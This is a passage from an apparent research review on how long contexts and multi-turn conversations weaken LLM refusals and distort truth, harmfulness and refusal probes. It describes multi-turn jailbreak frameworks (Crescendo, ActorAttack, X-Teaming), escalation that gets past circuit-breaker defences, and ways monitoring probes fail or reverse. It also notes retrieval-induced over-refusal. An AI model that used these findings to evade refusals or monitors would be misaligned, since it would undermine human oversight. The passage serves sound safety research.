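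Padding after the task is also a poor match for a new request late in a conversation. It leaves the task near the start of the input, with up to 200,000 tokens between it and the model's reply, while a new request at turn forty comes at the end. Padding before the task is a closer match, and performance on harmful tasks declined more slowly with that placement in both models compared, GPT-4.1-nano and Grok 4 Fast. The main results may therefore exaggerate the effect on a new request, although this comparison measured task performance, not refusals. The main results are more relevant to an agent that received its task at the start and has since filled its context with other material.

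The kind of padding also mattered. GPT-4.1-nano completed harmful tasks most often when the padding was fiction, followed by related articles, random tokens and other task descriptions. Grok 4 Fast showed no such order.

Some refusals came only after the model had made at least one tool call. These delayed refusals were a small share of the total, but the share grew with longer padding, especially for Grok 4 Fast. By the time an agent refuses to post disinformation, it may already have gathered the material for it.

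### Refusal or failure

GPT-4.1-nano's higher refusal rate may reflect a loss of ability rather than greater caution. Its completion of harmful tasks fell to a third of the original level, but its performance on benign tasks also halved. A model that has lost track of its task among 200,000 random tokens may reply that it can't help, and a judge could count this as a refusal. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training caused some of the extra refusals. From 200,000 to 800,000 tokens, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate fell while its ability continued to decline.

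The same problem affects Grok 4 Fast in reverse. Its drop in refusals does not necessarily mean more harm, because by 200,000 tokens the model could not complete even benign tasks.

Measuring refusal rates on benign tasks with the same padding would help to distinguish caution from failure. Suppose a model's refusals rise from 5% to 40% on harmful tasks and from 0% to 35% on benign ones. The difference is still 5 percentage points, so the model is no better at recognising harm. This comparison is necessary because Grok 4 Fast refused some benign tasks.

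Hadeliya and colleagues used all four models through online services, so they could not read hidden states. The refusal signal may have weakened, or it may have stayed the same while later layers responded to it differently. The services may also have applied their own safety filters.

*Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that models with tools still represent much of the information about whether a request is harmful, but apply a different threshold for refusing it, and that their refusals are easier to disrupt. Much of this change appears as soon as a tool is available, before anyone tells the model to use it. Results from AgentHarm therefore may not hold in conversations without tools.

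### Newer models and explicit requests

Newer models have replaced the ones Hadeliya and colleagues tested, and the newer models' refusal rates also differ widely without padding. *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (2026) reports refusal rates from 35.2% to 94.3% on AgentHarm's harmful tasks, and near zero on benign tasks for most models.

*Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (Fu, Shahgir and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 100 harmful requests, placed word for word in contexts of different lengths, as a control condition in a larger study. The average safety ratio was 100% with no added context, 96% at 16,000 tokens and 95% at 64,000. GPT-5.2, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 stayed at 100%, but Gemini 3 Flash fell to 72% at 16,000 tokens and 55% at 64,000.

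Lost ability probably doesn't explain Gemini 3 Flash's result. The researchers counted a request as successful only if a judge gave the reply the highest score for fulfilling it, so a loss of ability would have made the model look safer. The simplest account of dilution doesn't fit well either, because a model must find a request to carry it out. Perhaps attention becomes diffuse at shorter context lengths in the heads that support refusal than in the heads that retrieve content, but the study did not examine hidden states. For most of the models, 64,000 tokens of context barely affected the refusal of an explicit request.

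### Long documents about the same subject

Padding is artificial, since people usually give a model long documents to ask about them. *LongSafety* (Lu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models on 1,543 such cases, each with an instruction designed to elicit an unsafe reply and documents averaging 5,424 words. All 16 were less safe with the documents than without them, and only the two Claude 3.5 models scored above 55%.

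The scoring exaggerates the difference between safety rates with and without documents. With documents, a case counted as safe only if the model replied safely both when the instruction came before the documents and when it came after. Without documents, one safe reply was enough. Claude 3.5 Haiku's safety rate fell from 89.9% to 77.7% with documents, but requiring two safe replies would by itself reduce 89.9% to about 81% if the replies were independent. The rule can't fully explain the largest drop, Llama-3.1-8B's fall from 74.2% to 13.4%, because the same calculation gives 55%.

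Lu and colleagues then varied content and length separately in four models from the GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 families. At a fixed length, the models were least safe when the documents were relevant to the instruction. Random words had a similar effect to unrelated documents. To lengthen the context, the researchers kept the most relevant paragraphs and added less relevant ones. Both GPT-4o models became much less safe with the first 500 words and then changed little. The Llama models kept becoming less safe as the context grew, which is closer to what we would expect from dilution.

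Relevant text can also make a model refuse too much. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation*, studied systems that search for documents and add them to the prompt. Harmful text in those documents led models to refuse harmless questions, some models more than others. An average over many kinds of context could hide both effects, because extra refusals in some contexts would cancel missing refusals in others.

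Developers can try to fix the problem through training. A separate 2024 project, also called *LongSafety*, trained models on long-context safety examples. This made them safer on long inputs without reducing their general performance, and the safety improvement carried over to some other tasks and lengths.

Shortening the input may not help. *Does Context Compression Preserve Refusal Alignment?* (2026) tested systems that use an encoder to compress a context before passing it to the model. Compression reduced refusals of harmful prompts across the models and methods tested. On AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests, Mistral-7B's refusal rate fell from 42.9% to 31.5%.

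## When a direction changes meaning during a conversation

Irrelevant padding mostly weakens or blurs a signal, but the subject of a conversation can reverse it. Lampinen and colleagues at Google DeepMind showed this for directions representing truth and ethics. They didn't measure refusal, but they followed single directions from turn to turn, which few others have done.

### Building a truth probe

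The main experiments used the largest Gemma 3 model, which has 27 billion parameters. Lampinen and colleagues had a language model write yes/no questions and then rewrite each one to reverse its correct answer, and they filtered the results by hand. Because the set is balanced, a probe that only distinguishes "Yes" from "No" is right half the time. The generic questions covered basic science ("Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?") and the model's identity ("Are you a large language model?"). Other questions were about the subject of a particular conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (qualia are subjective experiences).

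The researchers ran each question twice, once with "Yes" filled in as the model's reply and once with "No", and recorded the hidden state at that one-word answer. This let them score answers that the model would never have given. They trained a logistic regression on 90% of the generic questions to predict whether an answer was true, and kept the other 10% for testing.

The probe always reads an answer that directly follows a question, so the token's role stays the same however long the conversation gets. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025) show why this matters in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*. They read the last token of whole conversations in two 8-billion-parameter models. Their truth probes worked well on short chats that ended with a lie, but poorly when more conversation followed the lie. Ending each conversation with the same request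 to look for lies in it improved the results a great deal. Even an irrelevant closing request, to count letters, helped somewhat, so part of the failure came from reading a different kind of token each time.

To track the probe through a conversation, Lampinen and colleagues used a margin score. If $\phi(q, a)$ is the probe's score for answer $a$ to question $q$, and $a_i^+$ and $a_i^-$ are the true and false answers to question $i$, then

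$$\text{margin} = \sum_i \big[\phi(q_i, a_i^+) - \phi(q_i, a_i^-)\big]$$

Suppose a probe scores the true answer 3 and the false answer −2 on one question, and the true answer −1 and the false answer 2 on another. Subtracting the false score from the true score gives 5 and −3, which add up to a margin of 2. The margin is positive even though the probe scores the false answer higher on the second question. Adding the same amount to every score leaves the margin unchanged, so the margin can't show when a threshold has become wrong.

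### Opposite day

The simplest test was a scripted exchange of three turns. The user announces that it is opposite day and asks for the opposite of every real answer. The model agrees and then gives two wrong answers, one of which places the Fortune 500 companies in Antarctica. Before the exchange, the probe separated true from false answers cleanly. The separation shrank after the announcement and reversed after the two wrong answers. A direction fitted to yes/no questions about ethics also reversed.

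In ordinary question-answering, the true answer is nearly always the one the model is supposed to give, so a probe trained only on such data can't distinguish truth from expectation. Lampinen and colleagues therefore refitted their probe after adding opposite-day versions of the generic questions to the training set. The expected answers to these questions are false, so a probe that relied on expectation would do badly on them. The researchers used the refitted probe for their other main experiments.

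### Consciousness and chakras

Lampinen and colleagues then replayed two longer conversations. One was the conversation from earlier published research about whether the model is conscious. In the other, the model describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. The margin stayed positive on generic questions throughout both conversations, but it became negative on questions about each conversation's subject, despite the stricter training.

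The model's own answers changed too:

| Questions | No context | After opposite day | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% correct | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | not given |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not given | not given | 0% |

The chakras result is the clearest. Guessing would give 50%, so a score of 0% means the model consistently gave the false answer. The consciousness result is weaker, partly because people dispute what the true answers are. The percentages in that row would also fit a set of only 22 questions, with 19 right at first and 8 right at the end. A score of 8 out of 22 is hard to distinguish from guessing. The identity questions count as generic, but accuracy on them fell to 63.3% after a conversation in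 which the model had claimed to be a god. The claim that generic facts survive therefore holds better for science than for the model's account of itself.

Lampinen and colleagues picked the layer where the probe did best on held-out generic questions, including after the long conversations. This slightly favours the generic result, because it made them more likely to pick a layer where those questions stayed separable. However, the pattern did not depend on this choice. It appeared at about layer 24 to 26, where truth first became reliably readable, and held fairly steadily through the later layers.

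Separate plots of the true and false answers showed that the consciousness conversation had also pushed all scores somewhat towards "false". The probe's threshold and its ranking had both changed, but the margin showed only the change in ranking.

### Changing the speaker, the framing and the model

Gemma had not written either conversation. The researchers inserted the scripts as though it had, which leaves open whether a model reacts differently to its own words. To check, they repeated the consciousness conversation with Gemma writing its own replies, and kept the user's messages as close to the original as those replies allowed. The readings reversed in much the same way.

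In another script, two copies of a language model argue about whether they are conscious. The margin swung back and forth depending on which side the model was playing. Each swing took a single message, so the swings can't be caused by text accumulating over a long conversation.

Fiction changed the readings much less than the conversations had. This was true even of a story about a language model that becomes conscious and has the same name as the real one, though it had somewhat more effect than the story about a civilisation inside the sun. The model wrote both stories at the user's request. The change seems to depend on whether the model has been speaking for a position, rather than on whether the position appears in its context.

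Lampinen and colleagues also tried to undo the change. They added one turn to the chakras conversation, in which the user tells the model that it is being evaluated and asks it to review its replies, and the model criticises them. The margin on chakras questions recovered substantially but did not become positive. Unexpectedly, the margin fell on generic questions, about subjects the conversation hadn't covered, although the model still answered 94.8% of them correctly. The researchers suggest that playing a critic of its own replies may make the model less confident in later ones, but they didn't test this.

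The 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 showed the same reversals in a weaker form, and the 4-billion-parameter version showed little change. Lampinen and colleagues caution that the smallest model may be worse at using context. They also tested Qwen3 14B, but only on opposite day, where its truth and ethics readings reversed. It answered only 52.2% of the consciousness questions correctly without any conversation, so those questions could not show a reversal.

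The reversals do not seem specific to logistic regression, since the directions found by Contrast-Consistent Search were, if anything, less stable. This method uses no labels and looks for a direction that gives "Yes" and "No" opposite scores on the same question. Of 100 runs, the researchers kept the 70 that classified at least 90% of held-out generic questions correctly in an empty context. After the long conversations, these directions often did worse than chance on the relevant questions, and sometimes on generic ones too.

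### Steering towards "yes"

The steering experiment, in an appendix, uses a different direction from the truth probe's. The truth probe reads the answer token, which is too late to influence the answer. Lampinen and colleagues therefore fitted a direction to predict, from the token just before the answer, whether the answer will be "Yes" or "No". Pushing hidden states along this direction should make the model say "Yes" more often, whether or not that is correct.

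In an empty context, pushing the model along this direction made it say "Yes" more often. After the chakras conversation, the same push made it say "No" more often to questions about chakras. After the consciousness conversation, the push still favoured "Yes" on questions about consciousness. The direction represents a bias towards agreeing, so the result is not evidence about steering against refusal. It also doesn't show whether the truth direction itself influences what the model says.

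### Role-play, belief or a mislabelled direction

Lampinen and colleagues favour a role-play explanation, in which the hidden states adapt to the part the model is playing while its underlying knowledge stays much the same. The argument script supports this, since something that changes with every message is hard to describe as a belief. The weak effect of stories also fits. The incomplete recovery after the correcting turn fits less well, though a model could carry traces of one role into the next.

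However, role-play doesn't always reverse a truth probe's scores. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) used prompts, in-context examples or fine-tuning to make Llama 3.3 70B speak as historical figures such as Darwin. They then used a probe to score false statements that the figure would have believed, such as that a luminiferous aether transmits light. The model adopted the characters convincingly, but its probe scores for these statements stayed close to those for other false statements. On a scale where the average false statement is 0 and the average true one is 1, fine-tuning on a character raised the scores by only 0.05. When a challenger said that many experts disagreed, the fine-tuned model stood by the character's false beliefs 14% of the time.

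Sturgeon and colleagues compared this with emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow harmful data, such as bad medical advice, makes a model misbehave much more broadly. The training raised the scores of false claims about historical atrocities by 0.28, and the model defended its false claims 56% of the time when challenged. If anything counts as a changed belief, the effect of this training is a better candidate than the effect of a character prompt. Lampinen and colleagues did not challenge their model in this way after the chakras conversation, so it is unclear whether the effect of that conversation is more like that of the training or the prompt.

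The probe may also never have measured truth, even if role-play explains why its readings change. von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) found in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* that many published probes respond strongly to something other than truth. In one test, the system prompt required answers in square brackets. The wrong answer followed this instruction, while the correct answer used round brackets. On Llama 3.3 70B, nearly all the earlier probes ranked the wrong answer above the correct one. Another probe had an AUROC of 0.98 on Gemma 3 27B when true answers followed an ordinary system prompt and false ones followed a persona prompt. Its AUROC fell to 0.20 when both followed the persona prompt.

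Their remedy resembles the opposite-day refit. They trained one probe on both plain facts and questions where the system prompt requires the wrong answer. They tested it on Gemma 3 27B, the model that Lampinen and colleagues used, with 15 personas, including a flat-earther and a medieval physician. Both kinds of answer appeared after the persona prompt. The probe's AUROC averaged 0.90 across the personas and was lowest, at 0.69, for a wizard from the Harry Potter books.

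Two teams gave similar extra training to probes on the same model, and one probe reversed while the other mostly held up. The probes read different tokens; von Klinski and colleagues used the marker that closes the reply. They also set their personas with a short system prompt and no conversation, and they leave longer conversations to future work. Running their probe on the chakras conversation would be easy and would show whether the conversation or the probe makes the difference. Passing tests for known confusions doesn't guarantee that a probe will work on personas. On Gemma 4 31B, an earlier probe scored at least 0.99 on all three such tests but only 0.17 on the personas.

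A reversed reading also doesn't show that the model has lost the information. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on five kinds of truth, including logical, ethical and fictional truth. Each probe worked well on the other kinds, but the probes' AUROC was about 0.55, barely better than guessing, on lies told to please a user and on statements made after a prompt to play a dishonest person. A probe trained on all the data together did well on everything, so a direction that worked in every case existed, but training on narrower data had missed it. Lampinen and colleagues trained only on generic questions, either with no context or after opposite day, so their experiment can't rule out a direction that would still separate true from false claims about chakras at the end of the conversation.

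Ying and colleagues also offer a better measure of geometry than plain cosine similarity. Theirs gives more weight to directions in which the test data vary:

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^{\top}\Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^{\top}\Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^{\top}\Sigma\, w_B}}$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the hidden states in the test set. Across pairs of datasets, this measure accounted for 98% of the variation in how well a probe transferred, while ordinary cosine similarity accounted for 56%. A team that refits a direction at turn forty could use this measure to avoid discarding the old probe just because it differs from the new one in coordinates that hardly vary.

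Truth and deference can also be separate properties. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) found that steering Gemma 3 along a truthful direction made its answers more accurate but did little to stop it from abandoning a correct answer under pressure from the user. Steering along a separate sycophancy direction did reduce these reversals. A truth probe might therefore miss some of the process by which a user persuades a model to change its answer.

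### Candidates for a mechanism

Lampinen and colleagues did not establish how the reversal happens. Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026) later studied this in *Representations in Motion* by comparing Llama-3.1-8B's truth directions under prompts to be honest and prompts to lie. The two directions were roughly parallel once true and false statements had separated, perpendicular in the middle layers, and nearly opposite in later layers. The model seems to work out what is true and then rotate the representation to produce the lie.

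Yang and colleagues copied the average outputs of selected attention heads from runs where the model lied into runs where it was honest. A few heads in the middle layers accounted for most of the shift towards lying, and copying their outputs also made the direction rotate. They conclude that the lying and the rotation share a cause, which is a weaker claim than that the rotation causes the lying.

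The same process could occur in a long conversation. If Gemma first represented the true answer about chakras and later reversed it, the earliest layers where truth is readable should still rank the answers correctly. However, Lampinen and colleagues found the reversal already present in those layers. This isn't decisive, because the two studies used different models and prompts, but the conversation may already have changed what Gemma retrieves by the time it reaches the question.

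Earlier statements could cause this change. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) reports that moving a premise's representation along a truth direction partly moves the representations of related sentences that follow it. A claim about chakras in turn three could therefore affect how the model represents an answer in turn ten, even though the hidden states of turn three stay fixed. The paper also reports that context irrelevant to a sentence's truth noticeably moved the sentence's representation along these directions.

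Even a paragraph or two of accompanying text can change the direction of a truth vector. Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, measured the angle between the truth vectors for a statement with and without such text, in four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. The vectors were nearly perpendicular in early layers and closer together in middle layers, but the average angle never reached zero. Text that contradicted what the model had learned in training turned the vector further than text that agreed with it. The accompanying texts averaged between about 50 and 660 words, depending on the dataset, so a large angle at turn forty wouldn't by itself show an effect specific to long conversations.

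### Features with a fixed meaning

Sparse autoencoders face the same problem as probes, because researchers usually give each feature one description and apply it at every token. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, trace the problem to the way researchers train them. If $z_t$ lists the feature strengths at token $t$, an autoencoder tries to reconstruct each hidden state while keeping a penalty $R(z_t)$ small. Leaving aside constraints specific to particular designs, this amounts to assuming that

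$$P(z_1, \dots, z_T) \propto \prod_{t=1}^{T} \exp\big(-\lambda R(z_t)\big)$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Because the right-hand side is a product of separate terms, the features at one token carry no information about those at the next. Every term also has the same form, so the method expects about as many active features at token 5 as at token 500.

Lubana and colleagues found that the number of dimensions needed to describe a model's hidden states rises steadily with token position, and that the correlations between tokens also change with position. With 500 tokens of context, a combination of the earlier hidden states could account for up to 80% of the variance in the current one. Some of that is expected, since 500 vectors span a large subspace whatever they represent, but the hidden states were also far more structured than artificial data whose statistics stay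 constant over time.

Their alternative, Temporal Feature Analysis, splits each hidden state into a part that earlier tokens predict and a perpendicular part that is new. On dialogues, the predictable part followed smooth paths that distinguished the user's messages from the assistant's. A role that builds up over many turns would presumably appear mostly in the predictable part, while the content of the latest message would appear mostly in the new part. If so, a monitor could score the two parts separately and use the predictable part to detect when the background has changed. Its developers would still need to establish what a score means against each background, which is where the chakras probe went wrong.

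### What carries over to refusal

These results suggest that a fair test of a refusal or harmfulness probe needs harmful requests on the conversation's own subject, each paired with a harmless request on the same subject. Checking that the probe still flags standard harmful requests inserted at, say, turn forty of various conversations could miss a failure. The truth probe would have passed the equivalent test, because it kept true and false answers to generic science questions in the same order, but it failed on questions that arose from the conversation.

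Refusal and harmfulness directions should also be judged by different standards. A refusal direction is supposed to track behaviour. If role-play leads a model to comply with a harmful request and the refusal score drops, the model's decision has changed but the direction has kept its meaning. It would have lost its meaning if the model complied when the score was high or refused when it was low. A harmfulness score should stay high whether the model complies or refuses, so a drop on the same request would be a failure of the probe or a sign that the model no longer represents the request as harmful. Like a harmfulness probe, the truth probe was meant to give a reading that didn't depend on what the model was about to say, but on the chakras questions its reading changed along with the model's answers.

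However, a complete reversal seems less likely for refusal than it was for truth. Someone who asserts that chakras have spiritual power must also reject the statement that they don't, so a role that raises the score of one answer tends to lower the score of the other. But a role that involves accepting harmful requests doesn't require refusing harmless ones. If harmful requests on the conversation's subject fall from an average score of 3 to 1, and harmless ones stay at 1, the AUROC drops to about 0.5 instead of towards 0. This failure would be harder to exploit or correct, because inverting the probe's output would not recover the distinction.

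## Harmfulness and refusal signals as turns accumulate

Two studies of conversations that escalate gradually towards a harmful request seem to reach conflicting conclusions. In one, probes classified less of the model's final reply as harmful when more of the conversation preceded it. In the other, harmfulness became easier to detect as the conversation went on. Neither study refitted the refusal direction at different depths, but both help suggest how a long conversation might affect it.

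### Probing the final reply

Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025), in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, studied two versions of Llama-3-8B. One was the ordinary chat model. The other had circuit breakers, a defence that retrains a model to change its hidden states on harmful text. If $h$ is a hidden state in the original model and $h'$ the matching one in the retrained model, training on harmful examples minimises

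$$\max\big(0, \cos(h, h')\big)$$

This pushes the two towards being perpendicular, while a second term keeps hidden states on ordinary text unchanged. The defence's developers reported that a variety of single-turn attacks succeeded only 3.8% of the time on average. The defence helped much less against automated conversations that escalated gradually, which succeeded in 54.2% of attempts, compared with 64.2% on the ordinary model.

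To investigate the difference, Bullwinkel and colleagues trained nonlinear probes (small neural networks) on single-turn replies. They took 2,400 prompt-reply pairs from the harmful data used to build the circuit breakers and 2,400 from the accompanying harmless data, and labeled each reply token harmful or harmless according to its dataset. On held-out tokens, the probe on the last layer of the ordinary model had an accuracy of 0.997, and the probe on layer 20 of the model with circuit breakers had an accuracy of 0.999. These figures are probably too high, because a random split by token can put parts of the same reply in both the training and test sets.

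The researchers then scored the final replies from five successful conversations they had conducted by hand. They first gave the model only the last exchange, then the last two, and so on up to the whole conversation. The final reply stayed the same, so any change in its hidden states had to come from the text before it.

As the researchers included more turns, the probes for both models tended to classify a smaller share of the reply's tokens as harmful. That share usually dropped sharply when they added the second-to-last exchange, though one of the five conversations was an exception. With the whole conversation included, the reply's hidden states were closer to the harmless training data than to the harmful data. When the researchers replaced the conversation with a direct request for the same content, the probes classified many more of the same tokens as harmful.

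Part of the sharp drop may occur because the last message in such a conversation often refers back to earlier ones, so on its own it may not make clear what the reply is answering. In the two conversations that Bullwinkel and colleagues plotted this way, the reply's hidden states formed a separate cluster when the model saw only the last exchange. Adding one more exchange may have moved them just because the reply now made sense. The researchers also did not test harmless filler turns, so length and position changed along with content.

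### Merged prompts and masked replies

Bullwinkel and colleagues ran two further tests to find which parts of the conversation mattered. In the first, they merged everything before the final reply into a single user message. The share of tokens classified as harmful barely changed, and the merged prompt still produced a harmful reply in four of the five cases. The markers separating the user's words from the model's therefore made almost no difference.

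This result could be reconciled with the finding by Lampinen and colleagues that role-play changed truth readings much more than stories did, if the text of the replies in a prompt matters more than who wrote them. The merged prompts still contained the model's earlier replies, and Lampinen and colleagues got their reversals with scripted replies that Gemma had not written.

The second test masked the model's earlier replies so that they could not influence the final one, but kept the user's messages. In some conversations, the probes then classified more of the final reply as harmful, so the earlier replies had been shifting its representations towards harmless. In others, the mask had much less effect, and Bullwinkel and colleagues suspect that the user's messages were mainly responsible for the shift. Five conversations are too few to say which case is more common.

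Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that the model continues to comply because each message lacks explicit harmful content, which keeps the model's hidden states in a region associated with harmless text. The results fit this explanation but don't establish it, because the researchers changed the context and measured the hidden states but didn't test whether changing the hidden states would make the model refuse. They also acknowledge that the probes may respond to some difference other than harmfulness between their training data and these conversations.

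The probes missed more of the harmful replies at a fixed cut-off, but those replies could still have scored above the replies in harmless conversations of the same length. The researchers scored no long harmless conversations, so the study provides little evidence about this ranking.

### Separating depth from content

Husieva and Alvarez studied three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They used three automated frameworks, Crescendo, ActorAttack and X-Teaming, to generate conversations of up to ten turns. For each turn, they prepared four versions of the model's input.

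| Condition | What the model receives | What the condition helps to isolate |
|---|---|---|
| Full context | The whole conversation up to that turn | The signal in normal use |
| No context | Only the latest user message | Harmfulness in the message itself |
| Neutral context | The request, stated plainly, after a matching number of harmless filler turns | The effect of depth without an escalating history |
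| Compressed context | The whole conversation inside one user message | The effect of dividing the text into turns |

Bullwinkel and colleagues did not have the neutral context as a control. For example, the average gap between harmful and harmless requests along some direction might be 3 for single requests, 2.8 after eight filler turns and 1 after eight turns of escalation. Depth would then account for only 0.2 of the drop. The other 1.8 would come from the content of the earlier turns and the wording of the last message, and the no-context condition could help separate these.

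Husieva and Alvarez also computed four difference-in-means directions:

- The *single-turn direction* compares harmful and harmless requests presented alone.
- The *control direction* compares the same requests after filler turns.
- The *multi-turn direction* compares the final turns of attacks with the final turns of harmless conversations.
- The *outcome direction* compares the final turns of successful and failed attacks.

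The directions come from 100 pairs of harmful and harmless requests in JailbreakBench. The two requests in a pair share a topic, so the subject matter largely cancels in the subtraction. The test set has 50 harmful and 50 harmless requests from another dataset, chosen not to closely resemble the training requests, which makes the test harder and more informative than a random split.

The token position of each result matters because the end of a message mainly carries harmfulness, while the template tokens after it mainly carry refusal. Husieva and Alvarez write in their abstract that harmfulness became more separable at the end-of-turn token. According to their methods section, however, they computed the single-turn, control and multi-turn directions at the last token of the user's message, just before the end-of-turn token, and computed only the outcome direction at the end-of-turn token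 itself. Since the methods section is more detailed, the harmfulness results are best read as applying to the end of the message.

### A clearer harmfulness signal

AUROC for harmfulness rose from early to late turns, especially for the multi-turn direction and in conversations from Crescendo and ActorAttack. Including the full conversation consistently gave the best separation, and removing the history or compressing it into one message generally made it worse. The signal was strongest in the middle and later layers.

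The multi-turn direction had the highest AUROC overall and was consistent across layers. The single-turn and control directions varied more across layers and did worse in early ones. Since the control direction behaved much like the single-turn one, extra turns alone probably don't produce the stronger signal. The comparison is imperfect because the control condition states the request outright, unlike most escalating conversations.

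Some of the rise was to be expected. Husieva and Alvarez labelled each conversation by its goal, so an opening message counted as harmful if the conversation was heading towards a harmful request, even when the message looked harmless and gave a probe little to detect. They also derived the multi-turn direction from final turns, which gave it an advantage late in the conversation. They suggest that later messages may be more explicit, but explicit wording in the latest message can't explain the whole rise, because removing the earlier turns lowered AUROC.

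The directions also differed across the three frameworks, with low to moderate cosine similarity between them. A direction usually worked best on conversations from the framework it came from. X-Teaming's directions were the least similar to the others and transferred worst. A probe trained on one kind of escalating conversation therefore may not detect another kind equally well.

### A proxy for refusal

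The outcome direction had a lower AUROC than the single-turn harmfulness direction in most settings. It also varied more between models and frameworks, and it was only weakly aligned with harmfulness. Husieva and Alvarez call it refusal-related, but they labeled each whole conversation by whether the attack succeeded, which meant that the model's final reply scored at least 0.5 on an automated harmfulness scale. A failed attack may have ended in a refusal or in a vague or useless answer.

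The label is especially hard to interpret in early turns. If a conversation ends in refusal at turn ten, the marker in turn two is also labeled "failed", even though the model may not have been close to refusing yet. A low AUROC in turn two shows that the final outcome is hard to predict that early, not that the refusal signal is weak.

The two AUROCs also measure performance on different tasks. Telling attacks from ordinary conversations may be easier than telling successful attacks from failed ones, since successful and failed attacks both pursue harmful goals. The outcome direction's lower AUROC is therefore weak evidence that the model represents refusal less clearly than harmfulness.

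Noise could also account for some of the weak alignment. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random error is nearly perpendicular to almost any given direction. If the true difference between successes and failures has length 2 and the error in estimating it has length 4, the estimate has a cosine similarity of only about 0.45 with the true direction. Its similarity with the harmfulness direction shrinks by about the same factor. Zhao and colleagues found a similarly weak alignment on single prompts, with better labels, so the separation between harmfulness and refusal is probably real. But we can't tell from these results how strong that separation is in conversations.

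### How both results can hold

Bullwinkel and colleagues measured representations at the tokens of the reply, while Husieva and Alvarez measured them at the end of the user's message. The choice of tokens alone can produce opposite trends, as Zhang and colleagues found when they compared a reply's own tokens with inserted template tokens.

The studies also differed in training data and labels. Bullwinkel and colleagues applied fixed probes trained to distinguish two datasets of single-turn replies. The best direction in the other study came from contrasting multi-turn attacks with harmless multi-turn conversations.

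Finally, the two studies measured different kinds of stability. Suppose that on single prompts the average hidden state is $(3, 0)$ for harmful requests and $(0, 0)$ for harmless ones, and that a probe flags anything with a first coordinate above 1.5. Late in a conversation, the averages are $(1, 3)$ and $(-0.5, 0)$. The probe now misses the average harmful request, as in the study by Bullwinkel and colleagues. But along a direction refitted on the late hidden states, the averages are about 3.4 apart, up from 3 originally, so the new direction could separate the classes better than the old one did on single prompts. The cosine similarity between the two directions is about 0.45.

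Even the old direction may still rank the requests correctly, because the harmful score of 1 is above the harmless score of −0.5. If scores within each class vary by only a few tenths, its AUROC stays close to 1, although the harmful score has fallen by two thirds. Husieva and Alvarez conclude that multi-turn attacks don't work by suppressing the model's representation of harmfulness. AUROC can't establish this, because it compares harmful conversations with harmless ones at the same stage, not with a direct harmful request. The representation could be much weaker than for a direct request and still be easy to detect.

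The results of Bullwinkel and colleagues don't show that the model no longer represents the harm, since a direction fitted to conversations might recover it. Researchers could resolve much of the disagreement by applying both kinds of probe to both kinds of token in the same conversations and in harmless conversations of equal length.

### Refitting a direction at depth

No published study seems to have refit the refusal direction at successively later turns in a conversation, which is necessary to test whether its geometry is stable. Husieva and Alvarez's outcome direction comes closest, but it is a proxy derived from final turns, and they did not fit a single-turn refusal direction to compare it with.

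*Knowing When Not to Answer* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, 2026) is a closer equivalent, but it studies a different property, whether a model's hidden states show that it lacks the information to answer a question. The researchers built 423 conversations in which each user message adds one piece of information about a task. A turn counts as underspecified until the user has supplied everything the task needs. In four models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, the researchers applied fixed single-turn probes to these conversations and trained new probes on them.

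In the middle and later layers, where the single-turn probes normally worked best, their AUROC fell to between 0.20 and 0.55 in three of the four models. At the low end, the probes mostly ranked the cases backwards, much as the truth probe did after the conversation about chakras. Probes trained on the conversations reached 0.925 to 0.935. The refitted direction was 57° to 81° from the closest direction in the space spanned by the single-turn directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.55 to 0.15). For comparison, single-turn directions fitted separately on two halves of the same dataset were 14° to 29° apart.

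These conversations were short, so a direction can rotate far within a few turns. Part of the rotation came from the model's own replies. When Kamiński and colleagues removed those replies from the context of one model, Granite, the rotation shrank slightly and the AUROC of the best single-turn probe rose from 0.789 to 0.829.

However, despite their high AUROC, the refitted probes may track the progress of the conversation or its vocabulary as much as any judgement by the model. Later turns are more likely to contain enough information, and a turn's relative position in the conversation was enough for an AUROC of 0.934. When the researchers compared only turns with the same turn number, the probes' AUROC fell to between 0.76 and 0.86. A classifier that counted words in the user's messages reached 0.79, about the same as the probes' average.

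The same baselines would be useful for harmfulness and refusal. An attack's vocabulary changes as it escalates, and a probe could detect that change without measuring anything that affects the model's decision. Without the baselines, a large angle between the turn-one and turn-forty refusal directions would be hard to interpret. The angles can also depend on the coordinates used. In the single-turn part of their study, Kamiński and colleagues found a gap between two kinds of unanswerable question in all six models, but it disappeared or reversed when they rescaled the hidden states to account for their variance in each direction.

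### A fixed refusal direction over a few turns

There is more evidence on how a fixed refusal direction behaves, although it covers very short conversations. In *ALTSTEER*, Kwon, Lim and colleagues (2026) computed a direction by contrasting harmful prompts that the model refused with harmful prompts that it answered. Because both groups are harmful, this direction should contain less harmfulness than the one Arditi and colleagues used. They flagged a prompt if the cosine similarity between this direction and the hidden state at the last template token, averaged over all layers, was above zero.

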